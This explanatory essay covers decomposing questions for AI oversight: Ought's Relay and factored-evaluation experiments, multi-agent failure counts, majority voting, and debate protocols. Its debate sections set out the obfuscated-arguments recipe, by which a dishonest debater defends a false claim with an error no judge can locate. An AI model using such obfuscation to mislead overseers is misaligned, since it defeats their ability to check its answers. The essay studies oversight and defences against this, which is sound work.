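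Unlike the participants in 1994, those in a more recent set of experiments had to find the split themselves. *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano Charreau et al., 2026) describes how groups of four in online chats answered questions such as how many steps there are inside the Buenos Aires Obelisk. One group compared it to a 20-storey building with 15 steps per floor, got 300, decided that was too many and settled on 250 (the true number is 206).

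In one experiment with 240 people, half the groups watched a short video telling them to split the problem, and the other half were told to share their first guesses and combine them. The groups that split the problem had lower errors, but only by about a quarter of a standard deviation (p = 0.04).

In another experiment, 160 people were told to split questions, some in groups and others alone. Errors fell by 0.69 standard deviations for people who discussed a question in a group, and by 0.28 for people who worked through it alone. The people who worked alone are the better comparison for an overseer, since workers in a tree don't discuss the whole question together. Nobody in the experiment worked alone for equally long without splitting, so part of the 0.28 may come from spending more time thinking.

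There is even less evidence on splitting yes-or-no forecasts. The forum post *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* reports a search that found no good tests of the common habit of multiplying the probabilities of everything that has to happen. It quotes a 2006 review of forecasting research, which warned that splitting can reduce accuracy when the parts are less familiar than the whole, or when people tire from making too many judgements.

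### How people choose subgoals

Estimation studies measure whether a split helped, but they don't explain why a person picks one split over another. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2022) studied that choice through route planning in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*. Suppose you want to walk from work to the post office and have never made that trip. You might head for your usual café first, because you already know the way there and can easily work out the rest. The route may be a little longer, but it takes less planning.

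Their model gives each subgoal a score. If a planner looks for a route from place s to subgoal z, the score is the expected value of

−(number of places on the route) − (time spent searching for it).

The planner chooses the chain of subgoals with the highest total score. The best set of subgoals for a whole area is the one that does best on average over all the trips someone might make there.

A subgoal can save a great deal of searching. On an open grid, 221 squares lie within ten steps of the start, and only 61 lie within five. A planner that checks every square in order of distance may look at 221 squares to find a goal ten steps away, but at no more than 122 if it first finds the halfway point and then starts again from there. The same subgoal slows down a planner that wanders at random, because it now has to hit one particular square that it could otherwise have missed. Whether a split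 helps therefore depends on how the helpers look for answers. In iterated amplification the helpers change with every round of training, so a split that suited an early model may slow down a later one.

Correa and colleagues tested the model on 806 people. Each person learned one of 30 networks of eight places by making 30 trips through it, then said which place they would use as a subgoal for each of ten trips. Among the theories that derive good subgoals from some larger aim, the one that took the amount of search into account predicted the answers best. In that theory, the planner tries all one-step routes, then all two-step routes, and so on.

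A simple rule did even better: choose the place that lies on the largest number of shortest routes between other places. People may use this rule as an easier substitute for the full calculation, or they may just like well-connected places. People's earlier choices were also only loosely tied to the subgoals they later named. When several routes were equally short, 75.3 percent of those choices fitted the subgoal, against 70.5 percent expected by chance.

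The rule has a rough equivalent for questions. "What does a kilometre of tramline cost?" comes up when comparing designs, planning budgets and checking a contractor's bid, so a good answer can be reused. Christiano's measure of complexity also favours subquestions that arise in many contexts, though his reason was security. The rule is harder to apply to questions because the participants could look at a map of their network between trips, whereas an overseer facing a new question has to think of possible subquestions before choosing among them.

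People also seem to like reuse for its own sake. In *Exploring the hierarchical structure of human plans via program generation* (Correa, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023), participants wrote short programs to steer a robot around a grid and switch on all the lights. They could store a series of moves as a subroutine and call it again. Two programs for the same grid each had 13 instructions, but one took 18 steps and used its subroutine three times, while the other took 15 steps and used its subroutine twice. Participants more often wrote the program that used its subroutine three times.

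Reusing the same ways of splitting questions suits iterated amplification well, because a model that often gets the same kind of subquestion has more chances to learn to answer it. But an overseer may apply a familiar split to a new question that it doesn't fit. For example, dividing a frog's volume by the volume of a typical cell gives an estimate of how many cells the frog has, but a similar division can't estimate the number of species in a pond.

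### Splitting by a fixed rule

Sometimes nobody has to choose a split. In 2021 OpenAI trained a model to summarize whole books by cutting the text into consecutive sections, summarizing each one, and then summarizing the summaries until only one was left. The rule was the same for every book, so the people who judged the summaries needed to know what a good summary looks like but didn't need skill at decomposition.

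The hand-written programs in the 2018 experiments worked the same way. The one for binary strings filled in the first star whatever the table contained. Christiano and colleagues needed skill only to write the rule once, and they could do that because they understood the tasks completely.

A fixed rule splits a task the same way whether or not the parts make sense alone. In a detective novel, a muddy boot in chapter 2 may matter only because of a confession in chapter 30. Whoever summarizes chapter 2 has no reason to mention the boot, so the detail is lost to everyone higher in the tree. An overseer free to choose the split could read the ending first and then ask whether each chapter mentions boots.

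## Writing and assigning subquestions

A helper who summarizes chapter 2 of the detective novel will look out for the muddy boot only if the subquestion mentions boots. The helper usually sees only the subquestion, so the overseer has to include everything the helper needs to know.

Take the transit example again. "What do trams cost?" might bring back the price of one vehicle, when the overseer wanted the cost of laying track. A more careful overseer might write:

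> What does it cost to lay a kilometre of tram track along an existing city street in western Europe, in 2026 euros? Leave out vehicles and stations. Give a low, a middle and a high figure, and name the projects they come from. You have 30 minutes. If you can't find three comparable projects, send back what you have and say how many you found.

The helper now has some context, the form of the answer, a budget and an instruction for what to do on failure.

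### What the helper needs to know

The amount of context is the hardest of these to get right. The agents who counted each YouTube view three times had too little, because nobody had told them what the views were for. But a helper who gets the project's whole history may use the entire budget reading it.

The overseer can decide which facts to put in a subquestion by asking whether each would change the reply. A subquestion about the cost of track should give the kind of street, which affects that cost, but can omit the city's rival plan for a bus route. It should also say to leave out vehicles if another helper is pricing them, because the overseer would otherwise count them twice.

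The test only works for facts whose importance the overseer recognizes. Moving the pipes and cables under a street can be a large part of the cost of a tramline. An overseer who doesn't know this won't say whether to include that cost, so two helpers may make different assumptions.

A reply in the wrong format can be useless even if the reasoning behind it was good. *MASLab* (2025) gives an extreme example from AgentVerse, a system in which a language model recruits a team of other models and has to list them in a set format. With a fairly small model, formatting errors that left the system without a final answer made up 57 percent of AgentVerse's failures on a set of mathematics problems and 53 percent on a broad academic exam. The remaining failures were wrong answers.

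Helpers also need to be allowed to say that they couldn't find an answer. If a helper must return a number, the overseer can't tell a guess from a finding. *MAESTRO* (2026), which tested teams of language models, reports that runs that go wrong often finish without a clear error signal. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of AI agents that produced a confident probability for a forecast, even though the later agents didn't check whether the earlier ones had found substantial evidence. Instructing each agent to report how much evidence it had found might have exposed the gap.

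### Deciding first what comes back

Ben Goldhaber, who ran one of Ought's experiments on splitting up work, advises overseers to decide what a helper will return before working out how the helper should do the task. He found that this simplifies the helper's job and makes the parts easier to combine.

In the frog question, for example, an overseer who plans to divide one volume by another will ask for the frog's volume in cubic millimetres and a cell's volume in cubic micrometres, but one who hasn't planned the last step might just ask how big the frog and its cells are. One helper could then return a length and the other a volume, and dividing them would give a meaningless result.

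The advice is harder to follow when nobody yet knows how to approach the question. Even then, the overseer can ask for something definite, such as three possible methods with a short note on how promising each is.

Experience with AI agents fits this advice. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but have trouble when they must deal with one another as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. A tree of questions avoids much of that difficulty because each helper works for exactly one caller.

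### The Relay experiment

Goldhaber drew his advice from Relay, an experiment based on a game that Buck Shlegeris, a coauthor of the 2018 amplification paper, proposed in 2017. In the game, a team solves a hard programming problem by email. The first player receives the problem and has ten minutes to write an email to the second player, and so on until somebody finds the answer.

Shlegeris imagined that players would keep a task list at the top of the email. Three players might each investigate one approach and summarize it. A fourth would read the summaries and pursue the best approach, with instructions to write down what happened and return to the list if it failed. He guessed that building the visible parts of an app would take less than twice as long this way, because the steps come in an obvious order. He doubted that any number of copies of himself, with ten minutes each, could translate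 a complicated English sentence into idiomatic French.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, was more pessimistic. Before the experiment, he predicted that the format would make work on one problem more than 50 times slower.

Ought ran the game from September to November 2018, with puzzles from the website Project Euler. These require some mathematical insight and a working program. One is to find how many ways 100 can be written as the sum of two or more positive whole numbers. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. Players shared a document for notes and a code editor. After ten minutes, a new player who had seen none of the earlier work took over. The website checked the final answers automatically.

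In total, 103 programmers volunteered. They started 40 problems, worked for 48 hours and solved four. The results on individual problems varied widely:

| Problem | Length of the relay | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prize Strings | 3 attempts | Solved |
| Empty Chairs | 7 players | Much progress, but no answer |
| A Scoop of Blancmange | 13 attempts | Answer wrong by 0.00000001 |
| Pandigital Step Numbers | 41 players | No answer |

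The 41 players in the longest relay made substantial progress, but one line of their program was still wrong when the last player finished. The problem was to count the numbers that use all ten digits and whose neighbouring digits differ by exactly one. The program recorded which digits a number had used so far, and the faulty line marked the first digit as unused.

The number 9876543210 meets both conditions, but the faulty program would have rejected it because it would never have recorded the 9. It is also the only ten-digit number that qualifies, as anyone can work out by hand. A player who ran the program on ten-digit numbers alone would therefore have got 0 instead of the correct answer, 1. That test requires no understanding of the rest of the code, whereas finding the faulty line by reading a long program in ten minutes is very hard.

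### What Relay can and can't tell us

Goldhaber and Owain Evans, who wrote up the experiment, concluded only that relays of inexperienced players are probably less efficient than one person working alone. This conclusion was tentative because they hadn't compared the two carefully. John Wentworth, a critic of factored cognition, reads the result as evidence against the approach.

The time spent on each problem supports the cautious reading. Forty-eight hours over 40 problems is an average of 72 minutes each, or about seven turns, which is within the range a single person would have needed. Relay therefore had little chance of succeeding on most problems unless splitting the work added almost no time. It also couldn't test a prediction like Shah's, because with a slowdown of 50, a problem that takes one person an hour would take 50 hours, longer than the whole experiment. Even the 41-player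 relay lasted less than seven hours.

There are other explanations for the failures. Ought noted that some participants couldn't have solved the puzzles even with unlimited time, so relays may have failed more because of the players than because of the format. Most people played only a few times, and players usually needed several attempts to learn to leave the next player in a better position instead of rushing towards the answer. The players were also mostly strangers and had no good reason to trust the code they inherited.

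Each Relay player also inherited all the earlier work, while a helper in a tree sees one subquestion. Nobody in Relay had to split a problem into independent parts, so it is a better test of handing over unfinished work than of decomposition. Ought's later experiments with its Mosaic software used trees instead.

### Which handovers helped

One player remembered opening a ten-page document that recorded everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. Reading it took the full ten minutes. The same player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a small, self-contained job. On a problem about prime numbers, for example, the team needed a fast way to check whether a number is prime, which someone could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem.

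Ought picked out three habits that seemed to help:

- Players used part of their turn to prepare the next one, for instance by restating the problem in simpler terms.
- They wrote tests for the separate parts of the program.
- They kept a list of tasks and marked which were ready to do and which were still too vague.

Players also began to label their notes, using square brackets or crossing out text, so that others could see what to skip. On one problem, several players spent their turns just tidying the document and writing next steps. A reader of the results suggested that every few turns someone should only organize the notes, an idea that players in at least one relay had already had.

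These habits are plausible, but nobody compared relays that used them with relays that didn't, and Ought thought it had learned nothing substantial about which strategies are best. Tidying notes also uses up turns. If it takes one turn in four, the other three have to become at least a third more productive to make up for it.

### Deciding who works on what

In a tree with many workers, someone has to decide which question each person sees next. Ought expected a human manager to do this in its experiments, but the job turned out to be harder than it had thought, probably because of the pace. In most sessions, up to ten participants spent about 90 seconds on each question, so a manager would have had to make a new assignment roughly every nine seconds while keeping track of several trees.

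Ought replaced the manager with a program that followed simple rules. The program never assigned two people to the same question at once, spread the work evenly over the main questions, and assigned subquestions before the questions that depended on them. Ought could not run experiments with many participants smoothly until it made this change.

A program can follow all these rules without understanding any of the questions, but it can't detect when a new reply elsewhere in the tree makes one of them more important. If a helper finds that the city isn't allowed to build on one of the two tram routes, any further work on that route's costs is wasted, but a scheduler that spreads work evenly will keep assigning it.

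### How a hard question runs out of budget

A node that asks for help passes on some of its budget, so the overseer has to guess how hard each subquestion is before anyone has worked on it. Suppose an overseer has 60 minutes to find out whether fares would cover the wages and electricity for a new tram line. A helper can look up the wages in five minutes and the electricity in another five. Estimating the fares takes 40 minutes, because somebody has to work out how many people would ride. The three subquestions take 50 minutes in total, which is within the budget.

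An overseer who doesn't know this may give each helper 20 minutes. What happens next depends on the rules for unused time:

| Rule | Time spent on fares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Helpers use all the time they get | 20 minutes | Unfinished, with nothing left |
| Helpers return unused time, and a new helper starts the fares again | 20, then 30 minutes | Unfinished, with nothing left |
| Helpers return unused time, and a new helper continues from good notes | 20, then 20 minutes | Finished, with 10 minutes left |

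Under the first rule, the overseer gets very precise figures for wages and electricity but no usable figure for fares. The problem gets worse in deeper trees. If every node divides its budget equally among three subquestions, a question four levels down gets 1/81 of the total, no matter how easy the neighbouring questions are.

Asking the easy questions first would solve the problem here, since 50 minutes would remain for the fares. But the overseer has to know which questions are easy. One way to find out is to give each helper two minutes to estimate how long the job will take. That takes six minutes in this example, which the overseer can spare.

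Ought's participants had the same difficulty. They discussed whether a helper should try to use the whole budget or return the part that seemed unlikely to help, but hadn't settled on a rule that everyone followed. Ought also found that limits of about 90 seconds made people frantic, and it became more hopeful about limiting how many characters they could read and write.

### Where teams of AI agents go wrong

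Developers now face these problems whenever they divide a task among several AI agents. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes that teams of agents often fail in the same ways as human teams, but that some of these failures can be more common among agents.

The most detailed count comes from Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They studied 1,642 records of work by seven systems, whose failure rates ranged from 41 to 86.7 percent, and sorted the failures into 14 types. Five of these types are closely related to how agents assign work and pass on information:

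| Type of failure | Share of all failures |
|---|---|
| Repeating steps already completed | 15.7% |
| Not recognizing when to stop | 12.4% |
| Not following the task as specified | 11.8% |
| Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| Losing earlier parts of the conversation | 2.8% |

Lost context may be a bigger problem than it looks here, because the category covers only agents that drop recent messages and return to an earlier point in the conversation. An agent that repeats a finished step may also be missing context, for instance because nobody recorded that the step was done.

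Clearer assignments help somewhat. When Cemri and colleagues improved the descriptions of each agent's role in one system, its success rate rose by 9.4 percent. That is a worthwhile gain for a change in wording, but far too small to fix a system that fails on most of its tasks. The systems they studied used models that are well out of date, so the exact figures probably don't describe current multi-agent systems.

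A more recent example is Anthropic's work on Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in 1995. In September 2026 the company published a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively.

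The solution was a shared record of how each statement had been split into smaller ones. Any agent could look up which pieces were ready to prove. Each piece was in its own file, so agents didn't have to edit one another's work. With this system, dozens of agents and one researcher finished in 11 days.

Anthropic then tried again with 1,000 agents and no researcher directing them. One agent led, with instructions to divide the work among the other 999. The helpers were instructed to ask the lead about unclear tasks, which addresses one of the failures that Cemri and colleagues counted. All the agents used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. They completed the proof in 28.7 hours and produced a third as much text as the first team.

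This shows that a very large team can coordinate without a specialized platform or a human manager. It doesn't show that the database or the hierarchy caused the improvement, because the second team also used a newer model, had many more agents and started with 47 smaller results that the first team had already proved.

Sharing information only helps if agents read it. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) gave simulated users everyday tasks that required them to share something, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. When agents shared a budget, designating a leader and stating priorities clearly improved the results. For food orders, preventing agents from ordering until they had read their messages rescued more failed orders than running the task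 again. These agents had a harder job than helpers in a tree, because they represented users with different wishes, while the helpers all serve the same question.

Mathematical proof is unusually well suited to delegation. A statement in Lean specifies exactly what a helper must prove, and Lean rejects any invalid proof. But a helper asked for the cost of tram track can follow every instruction and still be wrong, and no program can check the figure in the same way.

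## Combining answers and catching errors

Suppose an overseer asks whether fares would cover the running costs of a new tram line. Three helpers reply that wages will cost €6 million a year, electricity will cost €1 million, and fares will bring in €8 million. That leaves a surplus of €1 million, but the overseer should check for errors before reporting it.

Nobody estimated the cost of repairs, so part of the question is unanswered. The helper who estimated the fares multiplied 11,000 weekday riders by €2 and then by 365, as if every day were a weekday. If only half as many people ride at weekends, fares come to €6.9 million and the surplus becomes a loss. The replies also conflict, because one helper estimated wages for a tram every 20 minutes while another estimated fares for a tram every 10.

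To notice the missing repairs, the overseer has to compare the replies with the original question, not just with the list of subquestions. A rough independent estimate might expose the weekend mistake. The overseer can't see the conflict over timetables unless the helpers wrote down their assumptions.

### How errors add up

An answer built from many steps can be unreliable even if helpers get most of the steps right. Suppose an answer takes 207 steps, each step is wrong 1 percent of the time, errors are independent, and one wrong step spoils the answer. The chance that every step is right is then 0.99²⁰⁷, or about 12.5 percent.

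If three people do each step and we take the majority answer, that answer is wrong only if at least two of them are wrong. The probability of this is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003, so the chance that all 207 steps are right rises to 94 percent.

This improvement depends heavily on independence. Suppose each worker is still wrong 1 percent of the time, but a tenth of those errors come from a misunderstanding that all the workers share:

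| Workers per step | Errors that everyone shares | Chance that all 207 steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 12.5% |
| 3 | None | 94% |
| 3 | One in ten | 77% |
| Any number | One in ten | At most 81% |
| Any number | All | 12.5% |

Voting makes things worse when most workers are wrong. If each is wrong 60 percent of the time, a majority of three is wrong 65 percent of the time.

The model overstates the harm that errors do in trees like the frog estimate, where a small error in one part shifts the answer only slightly. It fits long chains of exact steps much better, and voting can work extremely well on those. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks,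 the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves.

Their system, MAKER, asked a fresh copy of a small language model for each move and kept sampling answers until one was ahead by k votes. If each vote is right with probability p and there is only one rival answer, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

For a model that is wrong 1 percent of the time, a lead of three votes gives a 34 percent chance of finishing the puzzle without an error, and a lead of four gives 99 percent. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Meyerson and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 mini, which was wrong far less than 1 percent of the time and got every move right with a lead of three.

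Even here, errors weren't fully independent. If they had been, the first two votes would both have been wrong on no more than one or two moves. The actual number was much higher when the system accepted long, rambling replies and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding those replies lowered the number, although one move still needed 18 rounds of voting.

MAKER had advantages that an overseer usually lacks. Every copy received the correct strategy in its instructions, so nobody had to work out how to split the problem. The system could also count votes by looking for exact matches, whereas two good estimates of the cost of tram track will rarely be identical. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) gives a theoretical account of why checking each small step works so well, but its model doesn't cover persuasive, confidently wrong messages, which are the most likely to pass up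 a tree uncaught.

### Ought's test with film reviews

In January 2020, Ought published a study of factored evaluation, which splits up the work of checking an answer rather than producing it. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90 percent likely to be true or at least 90 percent likely to be false. The expert then built an argument for the claim, whether or not it was true, from subclaims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

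Each judge saw one step. Some read a subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others read the main claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. The judges did not see the review, and they did not question the experts the way judges had in Ought's 2019 experiments with honest and malicious advisers.

At least four judges rated every step. Ought ranked their ratings and took the one at a chosen percentile, such as the median. The step passed if that rating was above a chosen threshold. The claim counted as true only if every step passed.

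Ought analysed 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, and collected 2,722 judgements. It tested each argument in three versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim; at depth 1, they saw the claim and quotations; at depth 2, the argument also had subclaims. In the table, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that were accepted.

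| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 49 | 49 | 207 |
| Judgements | 826 | 344 | 1,552 |
| Precision | 100% | 82% | 91% |
| Recall | 8% | 36% | 42% |
| Accuracy | 55% | 65% | 69% |

The perfect precision at depth 0 means little, because only two claims passed. At depth 2, 11 claims passed and 10 of them were true, but 14 true claims failed. The procedure classified 34 of the 49 claims correctly, compared with 25 for calling every claim false.

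These figures are probably too optimistic. Ought chose the percentile and threshold for each depth after seeing the data, to get the highest recall while keeping precision above 80 percent. The same fitting gave an accuracy of 55 percent at depth 0, even though judges there had no basis for their judgments and guessed right on only 20 of 51 claims when forced to choose. Other settings did much worse at depth 2. For example, accuracy was 55 percent with the median rating and a threshold of 75 percent.

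The best setting at depth 2 used the 1st percentile of the ratings and a threshold of 23 percent, which nearly lets the most sceptical judge of any step veto the whole argument. This makes sense because the judges disagreed widely about the same step but also tended to believe what they read. Their average rating was usually above 50 percent even for false claims, so averaging would have let more false claims through.

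Ought listed other weaknesses. Its own staff wrote the claims and picked ones that suited small trees, and some judges worked on several steps of the same argument. The results don't show that depth 2 is better than depth 1, even though some depth-2 judges had more text to read. The study is decent evidence that people who each see one step can catch some bad arguments, but weak evidence about how many they would catch in a larger tree.

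### Sound subclaims, unsupported claim

One of the arguments defended the claim that the reviewer was glad a film's *political statement* had spread around the world despite a ban in China. In simplified form, it had four subclaims:

1. The reviewer emphasizes the film's political statements about Chinese history.
2. The reviewer emphasizes its criticism of Chinese Communism.
3. The reviewer describes the film's politically charged reception.
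4. The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

A judge who assumes all four are true can easily accept the claim. But the fourth says only that the reviewer was excited about the *film*, and the other three don't say what pleased the reviewer. The second expert couldn't point out this gap, because the rules allowed only quotations from the review and no quotation states that something is missing. In fact, the reviewer welcomed the film's artistic treatment of history.

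A careful integrator could have caught the gap by splitting the claim into its three parts: the reviewer was glad, the political statement was the reason, and the film had spread despite a ban. Subclaim 4 covers the gladness and the ban, but no subclaim covers the reason.

This kind of mistake was common. Ought examined nine false claims that had passed under one setting and found that judges had overlooked missing evidence in eight. It suggested training judges better and letting the second expert write explanations, but hadn't tested either.

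Another argument, that a film was about high-school activists, contained an error that no judge could have noticed. The evidence was that the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats", but the reviewer meant that they were immature adults, and one was a college graduate. Anyone who read the whole review would have understood this, but the clues were too spread out to fit into a 200-character quotation. The judges needed more text, or a rebuttal that summarized the clues.

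### Arguments with an error nobody can find

The overseer's job is harder when the question is split up by an expert who may be dishonest. In *Debate update* (2020), Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano describe tests of debate, in which two experts defend opposing answers and a less knowledgeable judge picks a winner. Their debaters argued about physics problems. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both debaters knew was wrong, but neither could find the mistake in it. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

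Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, an enormous number. Quick tests show that it has prime factors smaller than itself, but finding them is extremely hard. A dishonest debater picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X, so it has none at all. At least one of those statements must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without finding the factors.

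There is a general recipe. To defend a false claim F, choose a statement A that has about a 50 percent chance of being true and that nobody can easily check. Then assert two things:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these two statements is false: the first if A is false, and the second if A is true. (In logic, "if A, then F" counts as true whenever A is false.) The debater can split both statements again, using new statements that are equally hard to check, and exactly one of the four will be false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, and only one is false. A judge who checks them at random would have to check 973 for a 95 percent chance of finding it.

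The Relay players could run their program on a small case to find the faulty line, but the judge here has no indication of which part of the argument to test.

Judges can't reject every long argument that depends on all its steps, because honest arguments often take that form too. Two honest arguments in the physics experiments had 20 to 30 statements when only partly written out, and judges often needed to be at least 99 percent sure of a statement to side with the honest debater. A judge who is 99 percent sure of each of 30 independent statements should be only 74 percent sure that all of them are true.

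Barnes explained how the same problem affects iterated amplification when a split includes questions the model doesn't know how to answer. A tree that uses such a split can give the wrong answer even if the overseer combines the replies perfectly, and it can look just like a good tree unless somebody unpacks the whole tree.

### Letting the honest side be unsure

One way to avoid the problem is to make the debaters write out the complete argument in steps that people can check. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2023) proved that, under rules of this kind, an honest debater can win with a manageable amount of computation, even against an opponent with vastly more. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version people can check may be far too long for an AI system to produce, even if the system's own reasoning was short. The debaters can then expand only part of the argument,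 which brings the problem back.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, instead changed what the honest side has to do. It no longer has to find the mistake:

1. One AI system, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims.
2. Another, the estimator, gives probabilities for which subclaims are true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
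4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

The prover earns points by correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors. In every round, the estimator's probability for a claim is compared with the probabilities it then gives for the claim's parts. In the last round, its probability is compared with the human judgement.

In the RSA-2048 example, if exactly one of the two statements is false, the estimator can assign a 50 percent chance to each being true and a zero percent chance to both being true. The prover doesn't know where the factors are either, so its guess about the direction of the estimator's error is no better than chance, and it earns nothing on average from the obfuscation.

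The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The honest prover has to know the right answer to every subclaim. The two systems need similar abilities and access to the same knowledge, or the prover could exploit mistakes that the estimator can't foresee. The argument must also be *stable*, meaning that small errors in the parts can't have a large effect on the whole. More exactly, if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the main conclusion must change with probability at most ρε, for some fairly small ρ.

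If a claim is true when most published studies support it, and two-thirds do, then ρ is 4. If the claim instead needs all of 99 studies to be right, ρ is 99. When an argument isn't stable, the estimator can still defeat a false claim, but an honest prover may fail to establish a true one.

The result also holds only on average over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular one. The proof builds a good estimator by a method that requires the correct answers, which shows that such an estimator exists but not that training will find it. The estimator's maximum size grows with the number of subclaims, and is 65,536 times larger when a claim is split into ten subclaims instead of five. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. Three coauthors later found and fixed the error.

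In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but thought the protocol didn't solve her original examples. Ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated was always a safe option. The difficulty was to stay safe without also losing honest arguments that look the same, such as a proof that needs all its steps.

Her objection seems right, but how much it matters depends on how many true claims have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving proved that a stable version exists whenever there is enough independent evidence, but someone still has to judge whether the evidence is independent.

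### Refusing fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer protocol that requires arguments to be stable. One debater splits the claim into parts and answers each one. The opponent can win immediately by showing that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in those answers. Otherwise, the opponent picks a part at random, with probabilities based on the argument's structure, and the debate continues on that part.

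Suppose a debater claims that 66 of 99 studies support a treatment, when most don't. The debater must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so checking one at random has at least about a one in four chance of finding an error. If the debater claims that only 50 of the 99 support it, a single error could reverse the result, and the opponent might have to check all 50 to find it.

The chances of catching the lie at each level of the debate multiply. With a one-in-four chance at each of three levels, a single debate catches the lie at least one time in 64, and 191 repetitions catch it with 95 percent probability, even if the opponent doesn't know which statement is false. The full tree would have 970,299 leaves.

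This guarantee is stronger than the one for prover-estimator debate, because it applies to each individual question and honesty is the best strategy whatever the other side does. But it covers the same class of problems, so it still doesn't extend to long proofs. For mathematics, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having the debaters write their proofs in Lean and reserving debate for claims that rest on messier evidence.

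Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, drop the opponent and have a person spot-check a single system's work. They doubt that two AI systems will have equal abilities and that one of them will tell the truth. If a result would still be correct with up to 5 percent of the answers wrong, then a false result means that more than 5 percent are wrong, and 59 random checks have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. The full protocol also has to stop the system from changing its answers once it learns which ones the person will check. Li and colleagues point out that the protocol requires that the whole computation is fixed in advance, which doesn't suit a tree that grows as the overseer thinks of new questions.

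Experiments give some support to keeping an opponent. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges in several studies were less accurate with a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, than with two debaters. Human advisers caused many of their judges' errors by obscuring the relevant evidence. But Chen and colleagues' worry about unequal abilities is also reasonable. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four kinds of oversight in which debate did best, but all four worked less well as the supervised system became stronger.

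### What a better integrator could repair

An attentive overseer could catch the missing repairs, the weekend riders and the gap in the argument about the Chinese film. A standard procedure can help less attentive overseers catch some of these errors. Barnes and Christiano added a compulsory question to each round of their debates, which was which answer is better given all the replies. They did this so that an honest debater could attack a misleading conclusion even when every statement behind it was true. They also let debaters question a saved copy of an opponent about what an earlier statement had meant. An overseer could likewise ask a saved copy of the helper who estimated the fares how often the trams were supposed to run.

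Shared mistakes are much harder to catch at this stage, because the replies agree and the overseer may have the same bias. The debate protocols don't remove that bias, since they all end with a human judgement. When a reader asked about this, Irving called it a big issue and gave the example of safety research, where people love to be optimistic that a new scheme might work. The remedy is to route questions to people, models or data that are likely to be wrong in different ways.

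Li and colleagues proved that no procedure for checking a fragile argument for a hidden error can do much better than theirs if its only source of information is asking people about individual leaves. When the tree has d levels with a sensitivity of ρ at each, and a different question at every leaf, any reliable checker needs roughly ρᵈ human judgements, however well it combines the answers. This is true even if the checker can see the whole tree and has an honest expert to help.

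Experience might still help, because the theorem assumes that the checker knows nothing about where errors tend to be. An overseer who has seen many tram budgets may know that estimates for moving underground pipes are usually too low, and would check those first. Skill also helps in splitting the question. If the overseer can split it so that the conclusion would survive several wrong answers, ordinary spot checks are enough.

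## Teaching overseers to decompose

An experienced overseer knows which figures in a tram budget usually turn out too low. A new overseer has to learn this, so somebody has to decide what good overseers do and how to teach it. William Saunders, who distinguished high-bandwidth from low-bandwidth oversight, approached the problem by describing three ways people imagine the human in HCH.

In the simplest case, somebody hires a worker, Bob, through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Bob reads a question, thinks briefly, and either answers it or writes subquestions for other workers.

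In the next picture, the "human" is a lookup table. A team of AI safety researchers, led by Alice, writes 100 million questions that it believes cover all human reasoning. For each question, it also writes the subquestions to ask and simple code that combines the answers.

In the last picture, Alice's team writes a manual for the overseer, Bob, on how to split questions. The team runs many experiments with people like Bob to see how they use the manual, then hires Bob to follow it and monitors his work. Bob is in effect a compressed lookup table. Saunders compares him to a translator, who can learn to translate any ten-word English sentence into German even though nobody could list all the translations.

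### Who makes the tree safe

Saunders thinks that the picture of the casual worker leads people to trust HCH for the wrong reason, namely that Bob means well, thinks like a human and writes in ordinary language that others can check. A very large tree of Bobs could still hand control to some unsafe process, deliberately or by accident.

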